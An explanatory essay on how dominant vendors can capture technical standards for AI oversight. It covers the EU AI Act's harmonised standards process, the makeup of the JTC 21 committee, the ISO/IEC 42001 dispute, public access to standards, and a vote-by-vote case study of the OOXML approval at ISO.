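# Keeping technical standards for AI oversight out of the control of dominant vendors

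## What AI oversight standards are and how a vendor can capture one

An AI oversight standard is a shared specification, test tool or set of criteria that people use to check, record or limit what AI systems do. For example, a standard might define what a system must log when something goes wrong, or what counts as passing a safety test. Regulators, customers and outside testers rely on these standards because otherwise each would have to invent their own checks, and nobody could compare the results.

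AI companies know the most about AI systems, so they often write the oversight standards, pay for the work and host the software. A company in that position can end up deciding how strictly its own products are checked.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

The usual definition of a standard comes from a guide by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The guide, as reproduced by HZN, Croatia's national standards body, defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs standard-setting in Europe, adds that compliance is not compulsory. ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, also treats standards as voluntary in a handbook on trade rules, and calls a specification that companies must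 follow a "technical regulation".

Standards are voluntary at first, but legislators can give companies a reason to follow one without changing its text. Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to high-risk AI systems that follow a harmonised standard, which means the authorities start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company can still prove compliance another way, but it then has to build the whole case itself, so most companies will probably use the standard.

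The law can come to depend heavily on the standard. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. Its preamble lists late standards and late national authorities among the reasons. It doesn't attribute the delay to vendors, but anyone who can delay a standard may also be able to delay a law that depends on it.

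A buyer can also make a standard binding by writing it into a purchase contract. The European Union's 2012 regulation encourages public authorities to choose specifications that every interested supplier can implement, partly to avoid lock-in to a single supplier. An industry body can bind its own members too. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes self-regulatory organisations that enforce rulebooks through membership, certification and access to the market.

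Sometimes a standard binds simply because everyone uses it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips, which was at one point nearly indispensable for training advanced models. CUDA is one firm's product, and it gained that position through the market, without a committee. Wide use can also give a standard some legal weight, since a court hearing a negligence claim may treat adherence to an accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care.

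### Text, code and test

People use the word "standard" loosely for several things that different organisations may control. A specification is the text that sets out what a product must do. A reference implementation is working software that shows one way to do it. A conformance test checks whether a product meets the specification. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, includes both laboratory testing and certification in this kind of assessment. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, keeps the text of its conventions for generative AI in one folder and its reference implementations in another.

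The separation matters because a reference implementation can change what a standard requires in practice. Suppose a specification requires a log entry whenever a human overrides an AI system, but the reference implementation records only overrides made through one vendor's control panel. Developers copy the code, and the people who write the conformance test check their test against it because it is what they have available. The narrower reading becomes the effective rule without anyone having voted for it.

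### The main kinds of oversight standard

Evaluation tools measure how a system behaves. One such tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MLCommons, a consortium with members from industry and elsewhere, publishes benchmarks for performance, quality and safety. Mueller and Yoo point out that a benchmark for bias, though it looks purely technical, contains a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable.

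The AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from the German electrical engineering association, describes the draft standards that would specify how. In the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention all trigger logging. An entry about an error must include its severity, the operation that failed and any attempt at recovery. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), neither the international standard nor its European companion was finished by June 2026. The first had reached the final-draft stage and the second the enquiry stage.

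Agents, AI systems that call outside tools and carry out tasks over several steps, need their own logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give developers a common format for these logs. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* rightly objects that the format has fields for the agent's name and version but none for who authorised it to act, or under what limits. Auditors need those fields, even though developers can debug without them.

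Protocols that carry permissions address that gap. OAuth, an internet standard from 2012, lets a person allow a program to act on their account with another service. The program receives a token that lists what it may do, so a token for reading a calendar doesn't let it send email. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools, uses OAuth for the same purpose.

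Assessment criteria apply to the organisation behind a system. ISO/IEC 42001, which became a European standard in March 2026, sets requirements for an AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2026), which is roughly how a company organises its development or use of AI and keeps improving it. An auditor can find that a company meets all of these requirements without testing a model.

Incident report formats determine what people record after a failure. Mueller and Yoo want a standard protocol for reporting a newly found flaw to the model's developer and to the other firms it affects. Such a form might have fields for the model version, the harm and the steps that reproduce it. Hardly anyone will collect information that the form has no field for.

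### Telling capture from influence

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes regulatory capture as industry steering regulation to its own advantage. That description is fine, but it makes a poor test for capture, because a vendor that successfully argues for cheaper logging has steered the rules to its own advantage even though it may have been right.

A definition based on power is easier to check. A standard is captured when one vendor, or several acting together, can pass or block changes to it against the interests of the people it is meant to serve. A reader can test for this by picking a change that those people want and the vendors don't, such as a longer retention period for logs, and tracing who can propose it, who votes, who rules on objections, and who has to accept the new code under the actual rules. If the vendors can stop the change at any step and nobody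 can bypass them, they have captured the standard. They have also captured it if they can pass a change that weakens oversight against those people's interests.

A vendor may send the best engineers, draft half the text and win nearly every argument without capturing a standard, as long as the other participants can still refuse what it proposes. That is ordinary influence, and it's how standards work is supposed to go. Because capture depends on whether the others can refuse, a captured standard can still be good for years while the vendor's interests happen to match everyone else's, and a fair process can produce a bad standard.

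Mueller and Yoo use an example to show how much a standards body's decisions depend on its consensus rules. In the example, civil society groups make up 15% of the participants, and most of them object to a decision. Consensus in standards work doesn't require unanimity, so the body can still declare it if virtually all of the other 85% agree and somebody has made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. If vendors hold those other seats, they can pass what they like. If the rules instead required consensus within each class of participant, the same 15% could block the decision.

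The line blurs when some participants know much more than others. Large companies employ full-time standards staff, while a small charity may be unable to tell what a technical parameter will do in practice. The right to refuse a change does little to protect participants who don't understand it. No formula settles these cases, and anyone judging them has to ask whether the other participants had a realistic chance to understand the change and oppose it.

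### The points of control

The cover pages of ISO/IEC's draft logging standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), show several points at which a vendor could try to gain control over a standard. They list the responsible committee, its secretariat, which ANSI runs, and the voting period, 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. They also include a request for readers to report any relevant patents they know of and a copyright notice that forbids copying without permission. Nothing on these pages shows that a vendor has control, and there are other points of influence that never appear on a cover.

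| Point of control | What a vendor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Venue | Take the work to a body with friendlier rules |
| Votes | Fill the seats with employees, partners and customers |
| Objections | Have complaints dismissed, or leave them unanswered until the deadline passes |
| Patents | Charge or sue anyone who implements the standard |
| Copyright | Put later versions under stricter terms, or forbid modified copies |
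| Names and accounts | Decide which version is the official one and who may publish it |
| Tests | Define a pass so that its own product passes |
| Money and access | Stop paying an evaluator, or stop giving it models to test |

One of these can be enough to capture a standard. Equal votes don't help much if a single company owns a patent that everyone implementing the standard has to use.

Some older disputes over standards test these points. One was over Office Open XML (OOXML), Microsoft's file format for office documents, which ISO and IEC approved as an international standard in 2008. That dispute was largely about which national standards bodies got to vote, and when.

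Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a browser interface for playing copy-protected video. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, published it in 2017. The dispute over it was about how the consortium handled objections and about legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

Relicensing means releasing later versions of a software project under different, usually more restrictive, terms. Several companies have relicensed their popular open-source databases and infrastructure tools since 2018, and some outsiders responded by forking the software, which means copying the code and developing it independently.

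### Neutrality is not independence

Much of the usual advice about capture aims at neutrality between vendors, which means that no single vendor controls the standard at the expense of its rivals. Neutrality is worth having, but oversight standards also need independence from vendors. A standard is independent if the vendors whose systems it checks cannot weaken it, even by all acting together.

Suppose five AI companies with equal votes and no patents are deciding whether outside auditors should see their logs. Each would rather keep its logs private, so they vote unanimously against access. This harms the public without harming any competitor. According to VDE, the actual logging draft lets third parties see logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and eventual deletion. There are decent privacy reasons for those conditions, but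 competing vendors could all want the same answer on how hard it should be to get permission.

A standard can also fail without being weakened, if a large vendor pushes for strict checks that smaller rivals can't afford. The standard then favors that vendor even though it is independent. The R Street Institute explains this with the "bootlegger and Baptist" theory, which says that sincere safety advocates and profit-seeking companies may back the same rule. The theory is named after American alcohol bans, which both preachers and illegal sellers supported.

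Mueller and Yoo see rivalry within the industry as some protection. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build applications on top of models want different things, so no one group should find it easy to dominate. They concede that rivalry won't by itself stop these groups from drowning out non-industry voices, or make outcomes match the public interest. These limits matter a great deal for oversight standards, because almost every check costs money for every company that has to pass it. Rivalry probably helps most between layers of the industry, because a firm that buys a model has good reason to want honest tests of it. It offers much less protection among model developers.

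### Why keep vendors involved at all

Barring vendors from the standards process would exclude most of the relevant knowledge. Their staff build and run these systems and have seen them fail. Governments can't match private salaries, which Mueller and Yoo cite as reaching $800,000 for new AI PhDs. Companies are also more likely to apply a standard seriously if they helped write it. Outsiders who write one alone risk producing something that doesn't work or that nobody adopts.

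*Taking Standards Seriously* goes further, arguing that private standards, which companies and other groups develop openly and adopt voluntarily, can do better than traditional regulation. It doesn't claim that such standards are ideal, but says critics should compare them with regulation as it exists, which is slow, short of experts and also open to capture. As evidence of capture, it cites a study in which industry groups had 170 times more informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did. As an example of slowness, it describes how EU officials spent over a year drafting an AI law for single-purpose systems, then had to overhaul it because of ChatGPT. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) takes a similar view of American state laws, preferring private governance in competitive markets with some public support.

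The argument from expertise seems strong, but the argument from speed has weakened since the EU had to delay its own law, partly because the standards were late. In fairness to Mueller and Yoo, they never say that every standards body is fast, and they admit that the shortcuts (majority votes, brief comment periods) tend to shut out people with fewer resources. ISO warned in *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) that private standards may suit their purpose but don't follow the disciplines of formal international ones, though ISO has an interest in saying so because it sells formal standards.

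Mueller and Yoo think good design can keep capture manageable. They suggest consensus within each group of participants, support for groups that lack money or staff, open proceedings, rules on conflicts of interest, and the threat of regulation in case companies write weak standards for themselves. Their precedent is ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. It has elaborate safeguards of this type and has kept working, though people still complain that a few domain-name companies have too much influence.

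That threat of regulation loses some of its force where the regulation depends on a standard that isn't finished. The safeguards also protect nobody until a standards body adopts them. Mueller and Yoo criticize ISO and IEC, which run perhaps the most prominent AI standards effort, because independent experts and civil society groups have no formal way to take part directly and must go through national bodies that set their own rules. Mueller and Yoo also note that a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs.

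## Choosing the body that writes the standard

The body that writes a standard usually decides who can take part in the work and who can read the result. In formal standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, national bodies vote on behalf of their countries. A consortium such as W3C or MLCommons belongs to its member organisations. An open-source foundation provides a legal home for software projects, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. A government agency writes the text itself and answers to elected politicians.

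The table gives the usual arrangement for each. Individual bodies vary a lot, especially among consortia and foundations.

| Body | Who decides | Cost of taking part | Access to the texts | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal body | National bodies vote | Usually a fee to the national body, plus travel and staff time | Working papers are mostly confidential, the public can comment on a late draft, and final texts are usually for sale | About six years on average for a European standard | Voluntary, but some European standards give a presumption of conformity |
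| Membership consortium | Member organisations | Usually an annual fee, often higher for larger companies | Varies; W3C publishes its drafts and final texts free of charge | Often faster, because no national bodies have to vote | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
| Open-source foundation | Maintainers decide on technical changes and a board controls the money | Usually nothing to contribute, though companies may pay for board seats | Usually everything, including proposed changes | Maintainers can publish a small change within days | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
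| Government agency | Officials, often after a public consultation | Usually nothing to comment | Drafts for consultation and final texts are usually public | Depends on politics and on the agency's legal duties | Binding if the law gives the agency that power |

The six-year average is a European Commission estimate, reported in EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). ISO can move faster when another organisation submits a finished text under ISO's fast-track procedure.

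Few standards bodies offer both openness and legal force. A foundation can publish a logging format in a week with every draft public, but no regulator has to accept it. In the EU, only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications, produce standards with a special legal effect. The Commission gave the AI work to CEN and CENELEC, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant in ETSI. Concern about capture therefore seems to have influenced the choice of body before drafting began.

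### How a private text becomes close to law

The AI Act describes its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 9, for example, says that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and leaves open how much risk that is. The EU has used this approach for product safety since 1985. Legislators write the "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the technical detail. For AI, the process has six steps:

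1. The Commission sends a formal request for standards. CEN and CENELEC received the first one for AI in 2023 and an amended version in 2025, after the Act had become law.
2. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards in working groups.
3. Members of the public can comment on a draft during a stage called the public enquiry, and the national bodies vote.
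4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of conformity starts only then, and it covers only the requirements that the standard deals with.
6. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

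Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires it to deal with bias in its training data, and a harmonised standard lists steps for finding and correcting that bias. If the company follows them, it is presumed to conform to that requirement. Most providers of high-risk systems can also assess their own systems, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* points out, so there may be no outside check before the product goes on sale. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the group that a company could tick every box and still cause the harm.

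In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must monitor the drafting in detail, but it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that fits the law. In practice, a private committee therefore decides much of what "acceptable" means. Its AI standards are also the first harmonised standards to cover fundamental rights, after earlier ones that dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys.

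### Counting the people on the AI committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others had clearly described as members, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages.

It found 143 people, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, 13 (9%) came from civil society, and the remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, according to the group's press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

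The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the search missed over a quarter of them. The group also couldn't confirm every membership. It seems too confident in saying there is no reason to expect some kinds of member to advertise their role more than others. A consultant can use a seat on the committee to attract clients, and so has more reason than a civil servant to mention it on LinkedIn.

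In January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and defended this as a natural feature of highly technical work. It also said that civil society had far more experts involved than in the standards work for other product safety laws.

A year later the official account had changed. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply gives no breakdown, and viewing the results requires a login.

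These claims may conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on how each source classified consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted its 24 consultants as independents, companies would have made up only 38% of its list. The Commission doesn't explain how the questionnaire classified them. That omission is awkward because consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them, which makes their interests the hardest to identify.

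### Who votes and who writes

A headcount of JTC 21's experts is a poor measure of power, because national delegations vote on the final drafts, not individual experts. The experts argue over the text in working groups. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work, but none of them has a vote.

National committees instruct the delegations, and a multinational can join the committee in every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained membership information for three of these committees. Corporate interests held 58% of the seats in the Netherlands, 56% in France and 50% in the UK, which still takes part in European standards work. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations, though a delegation's leader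 must present the national committee's agreed position.

The group also interviewed more than ten people who work on European AI standards. One described seven people from different countries raising their hands to make very similar points. The interviewee later realised that all seven had the same line manager. An officer on a national committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. Because the meetings are closed, these interviews are useful, and they are decent evidence that such things happen. They are weak evidence of how often, since several of the speakers are anonymous and a campaign group selected them.

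There is also some evidence that small businesses, trade unions and civil society influence the standards. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, runs the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Civil society experts also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. These groups have less money, however. The trade unions' EU grant for all standards work, including AI, averages €366,000 a year.

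### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

A better way to judge who has power is to look at a case where vendors wanted something that others didn't. This happened at JTC 21 with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. According to an expert who worked on both the international and European committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the European standard for quality management. JTC 21's editor for this item was a Microsoft employee who had also edited the international text.

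Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act covers products. They also objected that ISO and IEC's definition of risk includes risk to the organisation, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The standard's adoption in Europe in March 2026 does not reverse that ruling, because only a reference in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity.

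The vendors didn't get the text they wanted, which is good evidence that they hadn't captured JTC 21 on this question. They may still have gained time, because the dispute held up the work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies delayed things on purpose to keep the work at the international level, though nobody has proved it. Either way, late standards helped delay the Act itself.

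A European committee can't be judged on its own, because CEN and CENELEC have agreements that give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. Over a third of the standards on JTC 21's published work plan were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those ISO/IEC texts had a named editor, and six of the seven editors were corporate representatives. The EU-funded civil society organisations have no automatic right to attend the ISO/IEC meetings. A vendor can therefore win many of its arguments at ISO/IEC, and the European committee then has to find and remove the problems.

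### Who may read the standard

Formal standards bodies have traditionally sold their standards. This becomes hard to defend once a standard has legal effects, because people are entitled to read the law that applies to them without buying it. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought a case against the Commission over access to harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards they had requested, because these form part of EU law.

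The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal refers to it, and that the ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had left the question of such documents open.

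The Commission's reading is legally plausible, but it gives the public a right to the text only after the drafting is over. The public enquiry offers one earlier chance to comment. Even then, an outsider can't see which company proposed a clause or what alternatives the working group rejected. Participants can't easily disclose this either, because they are not supposed to reveal who else attended under the code of conduct. The Commission responds that anyone interested can apply to join through their national body.

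CEN (2026) reports giving the Commission permanent access to its draft standards. But the platform that holds JTC 21's documents records only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer or clients. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers of JTC 21 and may well know many of the experts personally. But if seven experts from seven countries all worked for one company, the officials couldn't tell from the official records.

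Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

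Both sides can find some support in that decision. It clears the Commission's own conduct, which is a separate question from how much power vendors have inside JTC 21.

### Having the Commission write it instead

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" as an alternative to harmonised standards. These are technical rules of its own that give the same presumption of conformity. It can adopt them when, for example, the standards it requested are late or don't deal properly with fundamental rights.

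Some people would stop private bodies from writing the standards altogether. At a March 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that the EU shouldn't outsource standards that support its policies. The EESC (2026) summary records a call for an accountable body with balanced representation. Moledo del Río's models were the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada, which set accessibility standards.

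A more modest version would have the Commission write only the politically contested parts. JTC 21 could settle the format of a log entry, because engineers who disagree about it can test which format works. But engineers with the same data could still disagree about how much bias a hiring system may show, because they care about different things. It makes sense for a public institution to decide that, since people can challenge its decision in Parliament or in court.

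The obvious objection is that the Commission lacks the expertise. CEN and CENELEC (2025) argue that specifications written outside the recognised process are less likely to reflect the views of independent experts, and may be impractical or less transparent. They want the Commission to use these common specifications only in exceptional cases. But they have a stake in this, since common specifications would compete with their own standards, and they keep their own working papers confidential while complaining about transparency.

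The point about expertise is more serious. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed all of JTC 21's draft AI standards. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission concluded it had the expertise to do the final review itself. But writing a standard is much harder than criticising a draft. To write its own specifications, the Commission would probably need outside experts, and many of the best ones work for vendors.

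Public control of the drafting doesn't keep vendors out either. The EU's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with independent academics among the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the companies that make these models still got their own workshops with the chairs, without other stakeholders present. Common specifications would attract the same lobbying. Their advantage is that a public institution is subject to rules on access to documents and has to take responsibility for the result.

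Starting again at the Commission could take longer than waiting for JTC 21, and nobody can say how much longer, because the Commission has little experience of writing such rules for AI. But JTC 21's standards are already late. The Commission originally wanted them in 2025, and by February 2026 the Official Journal still had no reference to a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The main duties have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, which leaves some time to write specifications for a few contested points, but probably too little to replace everything.

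The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Guidance doesn't carry a presumption of conformity, and a threat to step in only after the standards are finished does nothing to speed them up. A better arrangement would set a date after which the Commission would start writing the contested parts itself.

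Copyright is a further obstacle. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), says the EU still has to resolve copyright questions before common specifications can be accessible and compatible with international standards. It also warns that adopting common specifications before the EU reforms its wider standards system could cause fragmentation.

### Opening the system to other bodies

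The Commission proposed the wider reform in October 2026 to replace the 2012 regulation. It would set clearer deadlines for requested standards, keep common specifications as a fallback, and provide free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission thinks the changes would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to agree (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

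The biggest change for anyone choosing a venue would be that the Commission could send requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A consortium could then write a text with the kind of legal effect that only those three can offer now. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source and open standards, and expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open-technology organisation, argues in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that many important software standards already come from unofficial bodies with open procedures.

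Some unofficial bodies are much easier for a few large companies to control than official ones. Under the proposal, any body that takes on this work would have to publish a list of the stakeholders involved in each standard. The list would improve on JTC 21's secrecy if it named experts' employers and consultants' clients. But it wouldn't stop a consortium from giving all its votes to the companies whose products the standard will be used to check, so the Commission would need to look at a body's voting rules before sending it a request.

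## Deciding who may vote and when

A standards body with sensible voting thresholds can still lose control of a decision if someone brings in new voters shortly before the ballot. The best-documented example is the approval of OOXML, Microsoft's format for office documents, in 2007 and 2008. The decision belonged to JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology, which is also the parent of their AI committee. Individual countries' votes are on record, so it's possible to work out what the late arrivals changed and which rules would have kept them out.

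### Two formats and a fast track

OOXML's rival, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), grew out of the free office suite OpenOffice. ISO and IEC had already made ODF an international standard in 2006, by 23 votes to none according to Google (2007), which supported ODF. Some governments wanted to buy only software that followed recognised standards, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to want the same status for its own format.

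Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry association that publishes standards. Ecma's committee included Apple, Intel and the British Library, but two Microsoft employees chaired it, and its stated goal was a standard fully compatible with Microsoft's format. The text grew from 2,000 pages to about 6,000. In December 2006, Ecma approved the text and sent it to JTC 1, along with Microsoft's patent licensing terms.

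Ecma used the fast-track procedure, which lets certain outside organisations submit a finished text. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces ISO's description of the steps:

1. The members of JTC 1 review the text for a month.
2. All national bodies of ISO and IEC can vote in a five-month ballot and send comments.
3. Delegates hold a ballot resolution meeting to agree on changes that answer the comments.
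4. National bodies can then change their votes. If the text still falls short, the fast track ends, though the submitter can start again under the normal procedure.

In a normal project, members write the text themselves and encounter its problems one at a time over several years. Under the fast track, they receive the whole text at once. Someone who started OOXML on the first day of the ballot would have had to read about 40 pages a day to finish in time.

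### The first ballot

A country's national body can join an ISO/IEC committee as a P-member, which must vote and take part in the work, or as an O-member, which observes. Both can vote on a fast-track draft. To pass, at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies may be against. P-members' votes therefore count in both tests. Abstentions don't count in either.

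OOXML failed both tests in September 2007. Of the 41 P-members, 17 voted yes, 15 voted no and 9 abstained, so the yes share was 53% excluding abstentions. Of all 87 national bodies that responded, 51 voted yes, 18 voted no and 18 abstained. The no share was 26% excluding abstentions, which exceeded the limit by one vote.

Abstentions are left out of the count, so they help a proposal more than they seem to. Microsoft would have met the two-thirds test if five of the 15 opponents had switched to yes, giving 22 out of 32, or if seven of them had abstained, giving 17 out of 25. Opponents of the format seem to have understood this. In their leaflet, *DIS 29500 “Office Open XML” Fact Sheet*, they asked national bodies to vote no and pleaded with them not to abstain.

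### Twenty new members in Sweden

Before a national body votes at ISO, it has to settle its position. In Sweden, companies could vote on that position if they joined the relevant committee of the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) and paid a $2,500 fee. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, reported that more than twenty companies turned up just before the vote to support OOXML. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* reported that the result was 25 to 6 in favour, with 3 abstentions, and that Microsoft's partners had taken no part in the earlier discussions.

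The newcomers decided the result. If they cast more than 20 of the 25 yes votes, the established members cast at most four, fewer than the six no votes.

Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners "marketing assistance" to offset the fee. The employee made the offer to two firms and asked them to join and vote yes. Jason Matusow, a Microsoft standards director, said the employee had acted alone and against company policy, and that the company withdrew the offer when it found out. His account may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the other new members joined. Microsoft probably didn't need to pay them. A firm that earns its living from Microsoft products has its own reasons to want Microsoft's format to succeed, so a phone call may be enough to persuade it.

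SIS annulled the vote only because one company had voted twice, which its rules forbade. The rules allowed joining at the last minute. Sweden therefore took no position in the September ballot. Edge considers this a win for OOXML, since Sweden would otherwise have voted no. The abstention made little difference to the count, because Sweden wasn't a P-member of JTC 1 and its vote mattered only for the one-quarter test. OOXML would have failed that test even with a Swedish yes, with 18 of 70 votes against.

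### Eleven upgrades at ISO

The international committee, JTC 1, also grew, from 30 P-members when OOXML entered the fast track to 41 by the end of the ballot. Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics* lists the eleven new P-members as Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Malta and Côte d'Ivoire upgraded in the last few days, according to *P Country Upgrades Continue* (2007) by Andy Updegrove, a standards blogger and one of the sharpest critics of the process.

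These countries could have voted without upgrading, but upgrading made their votes also count towards the two-thirds test, which was the harder one to pass. Nine of them voted yes in September, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained.

Updegrove thought the pattern showed that the countries had upgraded to approve OOXML. He pointed out that long-standing P-members had held open debates where both sides could inform the national committee, while most of the upgrades came too late for opponents to make their case. That seems a fair complaint about timing, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft recruited the eleven countries. Edge, who found the upgrades fishy, wrote that one could only speculate about Microsoft's role.

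### The Geneva meeting and the second count

The September ballot produced 3,500 comments. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 separate issues (ISO 2008). Ecma answered them in a 1,600-page document. National bodies had six weeks to read it before delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008.

The delegates discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities, such as accessibility and date formats. They then agreed to vote on Ecma's remaining proposed changes by form, without discussion. About 80% of the roughly 870 changes were handled this way. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS 29500 BRM meeting* argues that the strong support for Ecma's changes showed that Ecma had taken the comments seriously and that the delegates had come prepared. Some certainly had, but a delegate who approves about 700 undiscussed changes at once is largely trusting Ecma, the submitter.

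National bodies had until 29 March to change their votes. This time OOXML passed both tests. P-members voted 24 to 8 in favour, with 9 abstentions, and 10 of the 71 votes from all national bodies were against. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) lists the P-members on each side, so readers can recalculate the result without the eleven upgraders.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
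|---|---|---|
| All P-members (yes, no, abstain) | 17, 15, 9 | 24, 8, 9 |
| Share in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | 53% | 75% |
| The eleven upgraders (yes, no, abstain) | 9, 1, 1 | 8, 2, 1 |
| The other 30 P-members (yes, no, abstain) | 8, 14, 8 | 16, 6, 8 |
| Share in favour without the upgraders | 36% | 73% |
| Votes against, all national bodies (at most 25% allowed) | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

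Even without the late upgraders, OOXML would have failed in September and passed in March. The upgraders did make it easier to pass, because supporters had to win over five opponents after September instead of seven. But the main change was among the 30 established members, who voted 14 to 8 against OOXML in September and 16 to 6 in favour in March. Ten P-members switched to yes, including Japan, the UK and South Korea, and only one of them, Trinidad and Tobago, was an upgrader.

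The upgraders also voted yes less consistently than one would expect if somebody had bought their votes. Turkey switched from yes to abstention, and Venezuela switched from yes to no and later appealed against the result.

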